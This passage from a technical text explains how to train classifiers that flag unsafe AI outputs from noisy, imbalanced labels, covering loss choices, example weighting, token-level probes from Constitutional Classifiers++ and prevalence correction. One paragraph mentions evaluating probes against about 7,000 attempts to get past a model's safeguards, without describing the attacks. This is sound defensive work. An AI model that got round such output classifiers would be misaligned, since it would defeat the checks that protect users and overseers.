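A developer may also want to know how well the best possible classifier could do. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) describes how to estimate the best achievable balanced error and AUROC from soft labels, even corrupted ones. The method does not extend to measures such as the F-score, which combines precision and recall, or to arbitrary labelling errors that depend on the content.

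### Losses that need no error rates

A loss is symmetric if the losses under the two labels always add up to the same number. Absolute error is an example, since it is 1 − p for an "unsafe" label and p for a "safe" one. Suppose the labeller errs at the same rate e on safe and unsafe outputs. The average loss on noisy labels is then

(1 − e) · loss + e · (1 − loss) = (1 − 2e) · loss + e

For any e below one half, the same classifier minimises both this and the loss on gold labels, so the developer doesn't need to know e. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) shows that when m and f differ, a developer using a symmetric loss can still optimise AUROC and balanced error without knowing the error rates or the prevalence. According to a later overview, *A Symmetric Loss Perspective of Reliable Machine Learning* (2021), optimising ordinary classification error does require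 knowing them.

The labels still have to contain enough information. *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019) derives an error bound for AUROC that is proportional to 1/(1 − a − b), in the notation above. That factor is 12 in the running example.

Absolute error is also bounded, so no single label can produce a loss above 1. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a false flag produces a large loss when the classifier is confident that the output is safe. But a bounded loss gives just as little weight to a real unsafe output that the classifier predicts is safe. The table shows the size of the gradient from an "unsafe" label, using the running example's error rates.

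| Loss | Score 0.001 | Score 0.01 | Score 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.500 |
| Backward correction | 1.111 | 1.102 | 0.612 |
| Forward correction | 0.082 | 0.466 | 0.489 |
| Absolute error | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.250 |

At a score of 0.001, the gradient of absolute error is about a thousandth of the cross-entropy gradient, so a new kind of harmful output that starts with a low score would need a great many labelled examples before the score moved. Forward correction also reduces the gradient, but only as far as the error rates justify.

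Absolute error also pushes scores to zero or one. If the labeller flags 30% of a group of similar outputs, a score of zero gives the lowest average loss, as it does for any share below one half. The developer then can't catch that group by lowering the threshold, and few groups may have more than half their outputs flagged when unsafe outputs are rare. Giving more weight to "unsafe" labels would change the one-half cut-off, which is one reason methods based on balanced error do not fail in the same way.

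Patrini and colleagues compared several noise-tolerant losses with cross-entropy on photographs without added label noise. On CIFAR-10, the 14-layer network reached 87.8% accuracy with cross-entropy and 76.0% with the sigmoid loss, which is symmetric and bounded. On CIFAR-100, which has fewer images per class, the figures were 68.5% and 58.2%, and Savage, another bounded loss, reached only 1.4%. The sigmoid loss worked only after they normalised the networks' outputs, because otherwise it stopped improving too early. On the film reviews with heavy label noise, the sigmoid loss beat cross-entropy by 72.8% to 58.1%, but both corrections with known error rates did better than either.

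*Peer Loss Functions* (2019) proposes an alternative loss that penalises a classifier for matching the noisy labels too closely, without requiring known error rates.

### The case for ignoring the noise

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise: Ignorance Is Bliss*, argue that a developer can often train on noisy labels as if they were correct. Their argument covers output-dependent noise as well, and rests on a quantity they call relative signal strength. With two classes it is

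(probability of an "unsafe" label − ½) / (η − ½)

or zero if this is negative. It is positive when the more likely label is also the more likely truth. With the error rates of the running example, it is 0.98 for a plainly safe output and 0.80 for a plainly unsafe one. It falls to zero only for outputs with a risk between 50% and 55%, which the labeller flags less than half the time.

Suppose the signal strength is above some level κ for all but a share ε of outputs. They prove that a classifier chosen to make the fewest errors on n noisy labels has, on average, an excess error rate of at most roughly

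ε + (1/κ) · √(V/n)

where V measures how flexible the classifier is and the excess is relative to the best possible classifier. They also prove a lower bound. In the worst case, no method that sees only the noisy labels can avoid an excess error of about half of ε, so a more elaborate method has little room to improve. The lower bound assumes that the developer knows nothing else about the noise. It does not apply to someone who has measured m and f.

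Large networks often memorise noisy labels, so Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues kept a pretrained image model fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its features. They tested this on CIFAR-N, a version of the CIFAR photographs labelled by human annotators, mistakes included. The linear classifier beat the best published methods on five of six sets of labels. On CIFAR-100N it reached 83.2% accuracy, compared with 73.8% for the best competitor. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where 40% of labels are wrong, it came second, with 95.7% against the leader's 96.3%. The pretrained features probably account for much of this performance, since the researchers found that accuracy depended on the quality of the features and that noise made little difference.

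The condition on signal strength can still hold in the running example, even though false flags outnumber true ones by 11 to 1. The condition depends on the share of similar outputs that the labeller flags, not on the share of flags that are correct. If the false flags are spread evenly over the 999,000 safe outputs, each safe output has a 1% chance of being flagged, far below one half.

The condition fails where false flags cluster. Suppose all 9,990 are in a group of 12,000 crime stories, so that the labeller flags 83% of the group. Signal strength is then zero for all 12,000, and a classifier trained without correcting for the noise learns to flag every one. They make up only 1.2% of outputs, so ε is small and the theorem's bound on excess error is little more than 1.2%. Yet even if the classifier also flags every unsafe output, its precision is only 7.7%.

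A guarantee about overall error is too weak for events this rare. A useless classifier that marks everything safe has an error rate of 0.1%, so ε would have to be far below 0.1% to rule it out. With a million labels, the other term in the bound, √(V/n), is 0.1% even for the least flexible classifier, where V = 1. The CIFAR-N results don't cover events this rare, because even in CIFAR-100N each class makes up 1% of the images, ten times the prevalence in the running example.

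The advice to train a small classifier on fixed features may still be useful for unsafe outputs, because such a classifier has less capacity to memorise individual false flags. The developer can still account for the noise, either by training the classifier with forward correction or by converting its scores into risks after training.

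## Giving examples different weights

A developer can keep the ordinary loss and change how much each example counts. The weighted loss is

weighted loss = Σ wᵢ · ℓ(yᵢ, pᵢ) / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of example i. An example with a weight of 3 pulls on the classifier as strongly as three copies of it would, and an example with a weight of zero has no effect. A weight can stand for the cost of an error, the balance between classes, trust in a label or the difficulty of an example. These purposes often call for opposite weights on the same example, especially when it is a false flag.

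### Cost, trust and difficulty

Suppose a developer considers a missed unsafe output 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and so gives "unsafe" examples a weight w of 99. If the labels are correct and η is the true chance that an output is unsafe, the classifier learns

score = wη / (wη + 1 − η)

The score passes 0.5 when η passes 1/(1 + w), which is 1%. A well-calibrated classifier trained without weights would make the same decisions with a threshold of 1%.

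Label noise changes which weight is correct. In the running example, a plainly safe output gets an "unsafe" label 1% of the time, so a weight of 99 would give it a score of exactly 0.5. A true risk of 1% corresponds to a noisy-label probability of 0.0189, and a weight of 52 puts the threshold there. Natarajan and colleagues also proposed a weighting method that builds the error rates into the costs.

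A trust weight is lower for labels that are probably wrong. When two of three judges flag an output and the chance that it is unsafe is 45%, the developer can label it "unsafe" with a weight of 0.45. This differs from a soft label of 0.45. The target is still 1, and the weight only reduces how much the example influences training. A network that can tell this output apart from all others will eventually score it near 1. To get the same effect as the soft label, the developer has to enter the output twice, as "unsafe" with a weight of 0.45 and as "safe" with a weight of 0.55.

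Difficulty weights give more weight to examples that the classifier currently gets wrong. *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (2017) introduced the best-known version for object detectors, where easy background examples dominate the loss. It multiplies the cross-entropy by (1 − p)^γ for a positive label and by p^γ for a negative label. With γ = 2, an output labelled "safe" with p = 0.01 keeps only one ten-thousandth of its loss.

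Focal loss keeps 98% of the cross-entropy on a false flag when the classifier scores the output 0.01. If a classifier scores every safe output in the running example 0.01, false flags account for 82% of the cross-entropy on safe outputs and more than 99.99% of the focal loss. A classifier that minimises the focal loss would give plainly safe outputs a score of about 0.15, compared with 0.01 under cross-entropy.

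### Balancing the classes

Class weights make a rare class count as much as a common one. The labeller in the running example flags 10,890 outputs and marks 989,110 as safe, so each flagged output needs a weight of 90.8 for the two groups to have equal totals. However, 9,990 of the flagged outputs are actually safe, so 92% of the weight on "unsafe" labels goes to false flags. Balancing therefore raises wrong labels' share of the total training weight from 1% to 46%.

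Balancing also pushes the scores of safe outputs close to the threshold of 0.5. A plainly safe output now scores 0.48 and a plainly unsafe one 0.999. If the labeller flags a group of harmless outputs 1.2% of the time instead of 1%, perhaps because they mention medicines, their score rises to 0.52 and the classifier flags all of them.

Unequal weights also make the training data less informative. A formula usually credited to the survey statistician Leslie Kish converts a weighted sample into an equivalent number of equally weighted examples:

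effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted examples that would give an average with the same variance, provided that the examples are all equally variable. Balancing reduces it from a million to about 43,000. With perfect labels and only 1,000 unsafe outputs, each unsafe output would need a weight of 999, and the effective sample size would be about 4,000. The figure is higher with noisy labels only because the formula counts false flags as real examples of unsafe text.

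A smaller weight of 10 gives an effective sample size of about 580,000 and lowers the score of a plainly safe output to 0.09. But false flags still make up 92% of the weight on "unsafe" labels, and that share falls only if some flags count more than others. Using the probabilities from three independent judges as trust weights would reduce it to 16%. Any class weighting also changes what the scores mean, so the developer has to convert them before reading them as risks.

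### Weights that correct for labelling errors

Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, derived trust weights that make the average loss on noisy labels equal to the average loss on correct ones. Importance weighting in general multiplies each example by the ratio between how often it would occur in the data a developer wants and how often it occurs in the data available. Here the ratio compares how often a text would have a given label if all labels were correct with how often the labeller gives it that label. If q is the chance that the labeller calls a text "unsafe", the weights are

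weight of an "unsafe" label = (q − f) / [(1 − m − f) · q]

weight of a "safe" label = (1 − q − m) / [(1 − m − f) · (1 − q)]

For a plainly safe output in the running example, q is 0.01, so an "unsafe" label gets a weight of zero and a "safe" label gets 1.01. For a plainly unsafe output, q is 0.90, so an "unsafe" label gets a weight of 1.11 and a "safe" label gets zero. The 900 correct flags therefore count as 1,000, which makes up for the 100 unsafe outputs the labeller missed.

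These weights are never negative when q is exact, so training avoids the negative values that the unbiased loss of Natarajan and colleagues can take. Liu and Tao show that the method works with any ordinary classification loss.

Estimating q accurately enough is difficult. If the developer's estimate for plainly safe outputs is 0.011 instead of 0.010, each false flag gets a weight of 0.10 instead of zero. The 9,990 false flags then have a total weight of 1,020, slightly more than the total for the correct flags. Estimates below 0.010 give negative weights, which the developer would normally replace with zero, so overestimates and underestimates no longer cancel.

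Liu and Tao report that estimating q with a simple probabilistic classifier did not perform well, but they leave out those results. They also propose estimating the density of examples around each point, which works when the data have few dimensions, but the features that language models compute for a text usually have hundreds or thousands. A developer who knew q could calculate η directly with the formula from the previous section, so reweighting is mainly useful for training a different classifier from the one that estimated q.

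### Dropping the examples with the highest loss

Another approach needs only the overall share of wrong labels. Neural networks tend to learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise individual mistakes, so a high loss early in training suggests a wrong label. *Co-teaching* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks side by side. In every batch, each network selects the examples on which its loss is lowest, and the other network trains on them. This exchange keeps a network from reinforcing its own selection errors. The share of examples dropped rises over the first ten passes through the data until it equals the share of wrong labels.

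On pictures of handwritten digits with half the labels randomly changed, co-teaching reached 91.3% accuracy, compared with 66.1% for ordinary training. With 20% of the labels changed, co-teaching reached 97.3% and forward correction reached 98.8%. The classes in these datasets were about the same size.

In the running example, 1.009% of labels are wrong, so the rule would drop about 10,090 outputs. Suppose the network has learned to score unsafe outputs 0.90 and safe ones 0.01. The loss is then 4.6 for a false flag, 2.3 for a missed unsafe output, 0.105 for a correct flag and 0.01 for a correct "safe" label. Dropping the 10,090 outputs with the highest losses therefore removes all the wrong labels and no correct ones.

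A network that has learned nothing yet gives every output a score of about 0.011. All flagged outputs then have the same high loss, and the rule drops 93% of them, whether or not the flag was right. On average, it keeps only 66 of the 900 correctly flagged unsafe outputs, and all 100 that the labeller missed stay in the training data labelled "safe".

Even a network that recognises most harms will give an unfamiliar one a low score, which makes correct "unsafe" labels look like mistakes. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 unsafe outputs involve a new kind of fraud. The labeller flags 45 of them, but the network scores them 0.01. The loss on an "unsafe" label depends only on the score, so each has a loss of 4.6, the same as a false flag with that score. The rule drops all 45 and keeps the five that the labeller missed, so the only examples of this fraud left in the data are labelled safe, and the network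 is trained to score it as safe.

Selecting within batches discards more correct flags. Han and colleagues used batches of 128, from which the rule would drop one example at this error rate. When a batch contains a correctly flagged output, there is a 28% chance that the other 127 labels are all correct. The correct flag then usually has the highest loss in the batch, so the rule would drop it even with the well-trained network above.

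*Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2018) points out that methods for noisy labels prioritize low-loss examples, which are more likely to be clean, while methods for unbalanced classes often prioritize high-loss examples, which are more likely to belong to the rare class. When the data are both noisy and unbalanced, a developer cannot decide which examples to prioritize from the loss alone.

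Some loss functions contain one of these preferences without explicit weights. *Dynamics-Aware Loss for Learning with Label Noise* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2023) starts from the loss (1 − p^k)/k, a compromise between cross-entropy and absolute error, and raises k during training. When k is above 1, the loss emphasises examples that the network already gets right. The table gives the gradient from an "unsafe" label as a multiple of the cross-entropy gradient.

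| Loss | Score 0.01 | Score 0.5 | Score 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Dynamics-aware loss, start of training (k = 0.6) | 0.06 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Dynamics-aware loss, end of training (k = 1.5) | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.85 |

The right choice for a flagged output that scores 0.01 depends on whether it is a false flag or a new kind of harm, and neither loss distinguishes between the two.

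Tracking an example throughout training gives more information than a single loss value. In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed the entropy, or uncertainty, of a network's predictions on medical images. The entropy curves for a mislabelled skin image and a difficult but correctly labelled one were almost indistinguishable. The researchers therefore counted the entropy as positive when the prediction matched the label and negative when it did not, then summed it over all training passes. The signed entropy of difficult images with correct labels typically began negative and later turned positive, while that of mislabelled images stayed negative.

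That helps only if the network eventually learns the difficult examples. In the fraud example, 45 flagged outputs among a million may never bring the score above 0.5, so their totals would stay negative, as a mislabeled example's would. The main tests also used artificial label noise at rates of 10 to 50%. A developer can use such a ranking to choose flagged outputs for human review, which is much safer than deleting them automatically.

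### Learning the weights from a small clean set

Ren and colleagues resolve the conflict with a small set of correctly labelled examples. Cheng and colleagues later used a similar pair of loops to weight labellers, but here each training example gets its own weight:

1. The program takes a batch and works out how a little more weight on each example would change the classifier after one trial step.
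2. It measures how that change would affect the loss on the clean set.
3. It gives a positive weight to examples that would reduce the clean loss, in proportion to the reduction, and a weight of zero to the rest.
4. It scales the weights to add up to one and takes the real training step.

The weight is proportional to

max(0, g_clean · gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of example i, g_clean is the average gradient on the clean set, and the dot product is positive when the two point in similar directions. A flagged output that resembles clean unsafe examples gets a high weight even if its loss is high. Training takes about three times as long as usual.

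One of their experiments combined noise with imbalance. They treated one CIFAR-10 class as "background" and gave that label to 40% of the images in each of the remaining classes, much as a labeller might mislabel unsafe outputs as safe. With ten clean images per class, learned weights reached 86.7% accuracy. The best alternative, which weighted classes by their known error rates and then trained further on the clean images, reached 86.0%, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The advantage was larger on CIFAR-100, at 59.3% against 55.8%.

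When Ren and colleagues instead spread the label errors evenly over all classes of CIFAR-10, random weights reached 86.1% accuracy, compared with 86.9% for learned weights and 68.0% for no weighting. Most of the benefit in that test came from disturbing training enough to prevent memorisation. Neither experiment resembles the running example, where the main problem is safe outputs labelled "unsafe".

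The clean set also has to include examples of the rare harms that the developer wants to keep in the training signal. If it contains ordinary financial advice but no examples of the new fraud, the 45 flagged fraud outputs may pull the classifier in the opposite direction from similar clean examples and get a weight of zero. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding ten gold unsafe outputs by random sampling takes about 10,000 expert reviews.

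Zhang, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed how learned example weights develop in very wide networks. At first, the weights of correctly labelled examples rise to one and those of mislabelled examples fall to zero. They stay there until the classifier fits the clean set closely. After that, the clean set produces almost no gradient, small errors dominate the updates, and mislabelled examples can regain weight. This late drift was small and slow in a test on handwritten digits, but it still gives developers a reason to stop training, or at least freeze the example weights, once the loss on the clean set stops falling.

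The proof assumes that the network always treats two examples of the same class as similar and two of different classes as dissimilar. Zhang and colleagues relax this somewhat, but their conditions still exclude an unsafe output that closely resembles safe ones.

### Weights that fade during training

Even well-chosen weights may not affect the final classifier. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with weights that favoured one class by up to 256 to 1. The weights had a large effect early in training, but after 1,000 passes most of the networks were indistinguishable from unweighted ones. On average, 82% of the differently weighted networks agreed on an image, about the same as the 78% for networks with the same weights but different random starting points.

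The explanation lies in how cross-entropy behaves once a network fits all its training labels. For a correctly classified example with a large margin z, the loss is close to e^−z. Multiplying it by w gives

w · e^−z = e^−(z − log w)

which is the same as reducing the margin by log w. For the class weight of 90.8, the reduction is 4.5. The network can keep lowering the loss by making all its margins larger, and a fixed reduction of 4.5 matters less and less as they grow. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later gave a formal account of the effect.

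*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) proves for linear classifiers that weights keep their influence if the loss falls slowly as the margin z grows, in proportion to a power of z such as 1/z. Multiplying 1/z by a weight w equals dividing the margin by w, so the effect of the weight grows with the margin. Experiments with neural networks supported the result.

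Byrd and Lipton also found that L2 regularisation, which penalises large network weights, and batch normalisation each restored part of the effect of weighting, but dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class changed the predictions even where weighting the loss had failed to. A developer with far more safe outputs than needed could therefore train on a random subset of them instead of using class weights, though this would do nothing about the false flags.

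Developers of output classifiers may stop training before example weights lose their effect. When Byrd and Lipton trained the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases, the effect of extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to settle, while developers usually trained BERT for three or four. A small linear classifier on fixed features usually cannot fit a million noisy labels, so example weights keep their effect however long it trains. A large network trained until the weights no longer matter will also have memorised the false flags, which is a worse problem. In a test where 5% of labels were wrong, the network could still fit them all, and weighting made little difference.

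### One label for a whole exchange

Weights can also vary within a single output. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers from Anthropic that check an answer while a model is still writing it. One is a linear probe, a small classifier that combines the numbers the model computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word) into a score z. The probe has to classify the text after every token, but its training data have only one label per exchange (the user's messages and the model's answer together).

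Copying an exchange's label to each of its tokens produces noisy token labels. If a 500-token exchange labeled "unsafe" becomes harmful only at token 401, 80% of its token labels are wrong. The errors depend on where the harm starts, so a single false-flag rate cannot describe them.

Cunningham and colleagues explain the consequence with two exchanges that begin with the same text, only one of which goes on to harmful content. Ordinary cross-entropy pushes the probability of harm to 0.5 throughout the shared text, even though that text is harmless.

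Their training makes two changes. It first averages the scores of the latest 16 tokens, so that one unusual token cannot make a passage look harmful:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

It then weights the loss at each position by how harmful the probe currently considers the text:

loss = Σₜ wₜ · ℓ(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here σ converts a score into a probability in the usual way. Both sums start at the sixteenth token. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores, and the researchers set it to 1.

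Suppose the smoothed score is −4 for the first 400 tokens of the harmful exchange and +4 for the last 100. The harmless beginning then gets only 0.13% of the weight, instead of the 80% it would get if every token counted equally, so scoring it as safe adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange of the same length, a single token with a score of +4 would get 86% of the weight if the rest scored −4. Training penalises that mistake heavily, which suits a system where one flag is enough to stop an answer.

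The weights within each exchange add up to one, so they do not correct for a wrong label on the whole exchange. If a harmless exchange is labelled "unsafe" and scores −4 at every position, training pushes all positions equally towards "unsafe". If a harmful exchange is labelled "safe", most of the weight falls on the harmful passage, which trains the probe to classify that passage as safe.

The researchers tested the two changes on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to get past a model's safeguards. They set each threshold so that the probe would refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Either change alone reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both reduced it further. Averaging over about 16 tokens worked better than averaging over far fewer or far more.

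The combined loss also beat an earlier loss that uses the highest score so far as the prediction for the whole exchange. The earlier loss gives a gradient only to the highest-scoring position, which can make training difficult. All of these tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and other kinds of harm may need a different window.

Cunningham and colleagues trained the probe on soft labels from a larger classifier, but they report in a footnote that hard labels from their synthetic data performed similarly. Those soft labels recorded one model's confidence, so the result is little evidence about soft labels that record disagreement among human raters.

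## Adjusting for how rare unsafe outputs are

Training on data in which half the examples are unsafe, or weighting the classes until they count equally, gives scores that are far too high for live traffic. A developer who knows the real prevalence can correct the scores with one multiplication.

### From equal classes to one in a thousand

The correction uses the same odds form of Bayes' rule as the calculation for several judges' votes, with a single likelihood ratio in place of the votes:

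odds of unsafe = π / (1 − π) × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often a text like this one occurs among unsafe outputs than among safe ones. It stays the same when unsafe outputs become rarer, provided that both kinds of output look the same as before. The developer can therefore divide out the training prevalence, π₀, and multiply in the real one:

real odds = score / (1 − score) × [π / (1 − π)] ÷ [π₀ / (1 − π₀)]

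Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of safe and unsafe outputs, so that the training odds are 1 to 1, gives an output a score of 0.99. That score corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 that the output is unsafe. At the running example's prevalence of 0.1%, the real prior odds are 1 to 999, so the corrected odds are 99/999 and the probability that the output is unsafe is 9.0%.

| Score after training on equal classes | Risk at 10% prevalence | Risk at 1% prevalence | Risk at 0.1% prevalence |
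|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99.1% | 91% | 50% |

At a prevalence of 0.1%, a score of 0.99 means a 9% risk, while a score of 0.999 means a 50% risk. Rounding scores to two decimals can therefore hide large differences in risk. Each category of harm also needs its own correction, because a score of 0.99 means a risk of only 1% for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

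On the log-odds scale, the correction adds the same constant to every output (−6.9 in this example), so it changes neither the order of the outputs nor the AUROC. A developer who wants to flag the top 0.1% of traffic can set the threshold from the live scores without the correction. The correction is necessary when the threshold is a specific probability that an output is unsafe. To flag every output with a risk above 1%, for instance, the developer has to set the threshold on the uncorrected scores at 0.91.

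*Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data* (King and Zeng, 2001) made this correction well known in political science, where the rare events include wars. A researcher can collect every war but only a fraction of the peaceful cases, fit a logistic regression, and adjust its intercept by the constant. Epidemiologists had already used the same reasoning for case-control studies, which recruit similar numbers of patients and healthy people even when the disease is rare.

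### Logit adjustment

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, use the same constant in the opposite direction. They want a low balanced error, so they want the classifier to predict a rare class as easily as a common one. The logit in the title is the number z that a classifier computes before converting it into a score.

*Generalised Balanced Softmax* (Zhu, Raman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of the method. In the first, the developer trains a classifier normally and then subtracts the log of each class's frequency from its logit. With two classes, this means subtracting log[π / (1 − π)] from the logit z. At a prevalence π of 0.1%, this raises z by 6.9, so an output with a 0.1% risk scores 0.5.

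In the second form, the developer adds the log prior during training and leaves it out at prediction. The loss compares the label with

p = σ(z + log[π / (1 − π)])

where σ converts a logit into a score. Training makes p match the labels, so z settles at the log odds minus the log prior. Adding the term during training therefore has the same effect as subtracting it afterwards.

Whether a developer should add or subtract depends on how the classifier was trained and what the score is for:

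| Training | To get the risk in live traffic | To minimise balanced error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss on random traffic | Leave z alone | Subtract log[π / (1 − π)] |
| Equal classes, by sampling or weights | Add log[π / (1 − π)] | Leave z alone |
| Log prior added during training | Add log[π / (1 − π)] | Leave z alone |

With unlimited data, both forms of logit adjustment lead to the same classifier. With limited data they can differ, because only the training-time form affects the features the network learns. In theory, the log prior should be used at full strength. But Zhu and colleagues multiplied it by a coefficient and found that full strength did not give the highest average recall on most of their image datasets.

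The form applied after training also requires the unadjusted scores to match the true probabilities in the training data. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) calls this the calibration assumption.

Logit adjustment mostly trades precision for recall, which is a poor trade when false flags already outnumber true ones. In *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Dong and Zhong (2026) compared six losses for identifying cell types from gene activity, in 162 training runs. They counted a cell type as rare if it made up less than 5% of the training data. Logit adjustment raised recall on rare types but had the lowest precision on them of the six. Its average area under the precision-recall curve, which measures ranking quality across all thresholds, was 0.700 for rare types, compared with 0.712 for ordinary cross-entropy. The method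 had in effect lowered the threshold, which a developer can do without retraining, and had not separated the classes any better.

### Adjusting twice

Enriched sampling, class weights, a log prior in the loss and score correction all shift the log odds. This causes problems when two people on a team each make one of these changes without knowing about the other's.

The changes can cancel each other out. Suppose a developer gives unsafe examples the cost weight of 99 from the previous section, so that scores pass 0.5 at a risk of 1%. A colleague notices that the scores are too high to be risks and divides the odds by 99. The scores are now correct as risks, but if the threshold stays at 0.5, the classifier flags only outputs that are more likely unsafe than not. To keep the original preference for catching unsafe outputs, the team has to lower the threshold to 0.01.

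Adjustments can also compound. If a developer trains on equal classes and then applies logit adjustment based on the original frequencies, each step multiplies the odds by 999. An output with a one-in-a-million risk would score about 0.5, and the classifier would flag almost everything. The opposite error occurs when a developer applies the correction for equal classes to a classifier trained on random traffic, whose scores already reflect how rare unsafe outputs are. An output with a 90% risk then appears to have a 0.9% risk.

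*How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports a mild version of the problem on a set of photographs in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. With the paper's own augmentation method, accuracy was 45.8% using balanced sampling, 47.2% using logit adjustment, and 45.0% using both. Compared with logit adjustment alone, using both raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common classes from 62.4% to 48.7%.

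A developer can catch such errors by averaging the corrected scores over a random sample of live traffic. The average of well-calibrated risks equals the prevalence, so an average far from the expected prevalence, such as 20% or one in a million, indicates an error. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) uses a related average to make the correction itself. It argues that class frequencies can be the wrong prior to remove, and instead calculates the prior from the trained model's predicted probabilities.

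### Estimating an unknown prevalence

The correction requires the real prevalence, which a developer seldom knows. The simplest estimate comes from the share of outputs that a labeller or classifier flags. True and false flags together make up

flag rate = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f

and solving for π gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

π = (flag rate − f) / (1 − m − f)

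In the running example, the flag rate is 1.089%, so the estimate is 0.089%/0.89, or 0.1%, which matches the true rate. But the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in f changes the estimate a lot. If the developer believes f is 0.9% instead of 1%, the estimate roughly doubles to 0.21%. If they believe it is 1.1%, the estimate becomes −0.01%. Errors in the miss rate matter far less. Mistakenly doubling m to 20% only raises the estimate to 0.11%.

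Measuring f precisely enough takes many gold labels. With 10,000 safe outputs, the standard error of f is 0.1 percentage points, which is as large as the prevalence. Experts could instead read 10,000 random outputs and count the unsafe ones, which estimates the prevalence directly with a standard error of 0.03 points.

The formula is more stable when the detector is stricter about what it flags. The reluctant labeller described earlier has a miss rate of 50% and a false-flag rate of 0.1%. If f is off by a tenth for this labeller, the estimate moves only to 0.08% or 0.12%. When estimating prevalence, it is worth missing half of the unsafe outputs to get this stability, as long as the developer knows roughly what share the labeller misses.

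Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend the idea to any number of classes:

1. On labelled examples from the training distribution, count how often the classifier predicts each class for each true class. These counts form a confusion matrix.
2. Run the classifier on unlabelled live outputs and record how often it predicts each class.
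3. Invert the matrix to find how much commoner or rarer each class has become.
4. Use those ratios to correct the scores, or as weights for retraining.

With two classes, this is the Rogan and Gladen formula in another notation. The classifier can be biased or uncalibrated, because the matrix records its errors. The matrix only has to be invertible, which for two classes means that m + f is not 1. An invertible matrix can still be so inaccurate that the estimate is useless, as the example with f shows.

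Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) use the scores instead of counting flags. Their method starts with the training prevalence as its estimate. It then repeatedly corrects every live score to the current estimate, using the odds rule above, and takes the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate. This is an expectation-maximisation algorithm like Dawid and Skene's, but it uses one classifier's scores in place of several judges' votes.

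Suppose the classifier has the error rates of the running example and was trained on equal classes, so that it scores flagged outputs 0.989 and the rest 0.092. The estimated prevalence starts at 50%, falls to 10.2% after one round and 0.44% after five, and eventually reaches 0.1%. The estimate can never be negative, so an error in the scores can go unnoticed. If the scores reflect a false-flag rate of 1.1% instead of 1%, the method converges to zero, and the developer may wrongly conclude that there are no unsafe outputs.

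*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that the iterative method consistently beat the confusion-matrix method in earlier comparisons when researchers first calibrated the scores in a way that also corrects for bias. The iterative method needs an accurate probability for every class, not only the most likely one.

Zhang and colleagues propose a method with weaker requirements. It accepts the most confident predictions, estimates class frequencies from them, and then works through the remaining examples in order of confidence. At each step, it corrects the scores to match the current frequency estimates, counts only the most likely class, and updates the estimates. This worked better than the iterative method on photographs and handwritten digits. But counting only the most likely class can miss a rare class entirely. In the running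 example, even a flagged output has only an 8.3% chance of being unsafe, so every output would count as safe at the true prevalence.

The iterative method and the confusion-matrix method use labelled examples of both safe and unsafe outputs to estimate prevalence in unlabelled traffic. A developer who has labels only for unsafe outputs needs different methods, which the next section covers.

### When unsafe training examples look different

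All of these corrections assume label shift, a change in how common each class is but not in what its members look like. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a disease that becomes more common while its symptoms stay the same. Here, the safe and unsafe examples in the training set must each resemble their counterparts in live traffic.

Red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, rarely produces such examples, because attackers concentrate on certain harms and tricks. Synthetic examples have the same weakness. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how developers at Alibaba built training data for a family of safety classifiers. Models trained to be safe rarely produce unsafe text, so the developers generated much of it with base models, which lack that training. They also had a model write prompts around lists of keywords, such as "TNT" and "black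 powder" for explosives. In live traffic, the unsafe outputs come from a safety-trained model, often in reply to prompts without any such keyword.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose explicit instructions for weapons make up half of the unsafe training examples but only 5% of real unsafe outputs, while subtle encouragement of self-harm makes up 1% of the unsafe training examples but 40% of real unsafe outputs. Some safe outputs resemble each type. The developer trains on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, then corrects for the true prevalence of unsafe outputs, which is 0.1%.

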